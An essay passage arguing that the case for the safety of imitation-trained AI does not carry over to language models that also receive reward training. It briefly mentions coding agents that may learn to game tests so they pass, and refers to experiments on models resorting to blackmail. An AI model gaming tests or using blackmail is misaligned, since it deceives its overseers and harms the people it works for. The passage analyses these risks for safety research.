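Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators. They do consider systems that developers train by reward to be as competent as possible over long periods a threat to human survival, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently. The leading language models don't fit neatly into either category, because they begin as imitators and then receive a lot of training by reward.

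Byrnes's *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* argues that imitation still accounts for most of what these models can do. One reader who found the essay persuasive highlighted its point that imitation teaches something with every word fragment, whereas training by reward (reinforcement learning, or RL) needs far more text to teach anything new. Suppose a model writes 10,000 fragments to solve a problem and then learns only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. If it had instead copied a human solution of the same length and learned a tenth of a bit from each fragment, it would have received 1,000 bits.

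Even if Byrnes is right about where the abilities come from, the safety argument doesn't extend to these models. An imitator is supposed to be safe because it is trained only to resemble people. Someone who learned chess entirely from books and now plays for money will use the book moves to win. Similarly, a small amount of training by reward could direct a large stock of imitated abilities towards results, including any skill at prediction gained from learning to predict text.

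How far training by reward moves a model away from imitation depends on what is rewarded. A chatbot lightly trained to suit human raters is still close to an imitator. An agent rewarded for finishing long programming tasks is further away, because it may have learned to do things no programmer would do if they make the tests pass. Training by reward can also make a model better behaved, as it did in Anthropic's experiments on blackmail. Developers who want to rely on a model's good behaviour therefore have to examine what they rewarded, since the model's origin in human text is no longer enough to show how it will behave.
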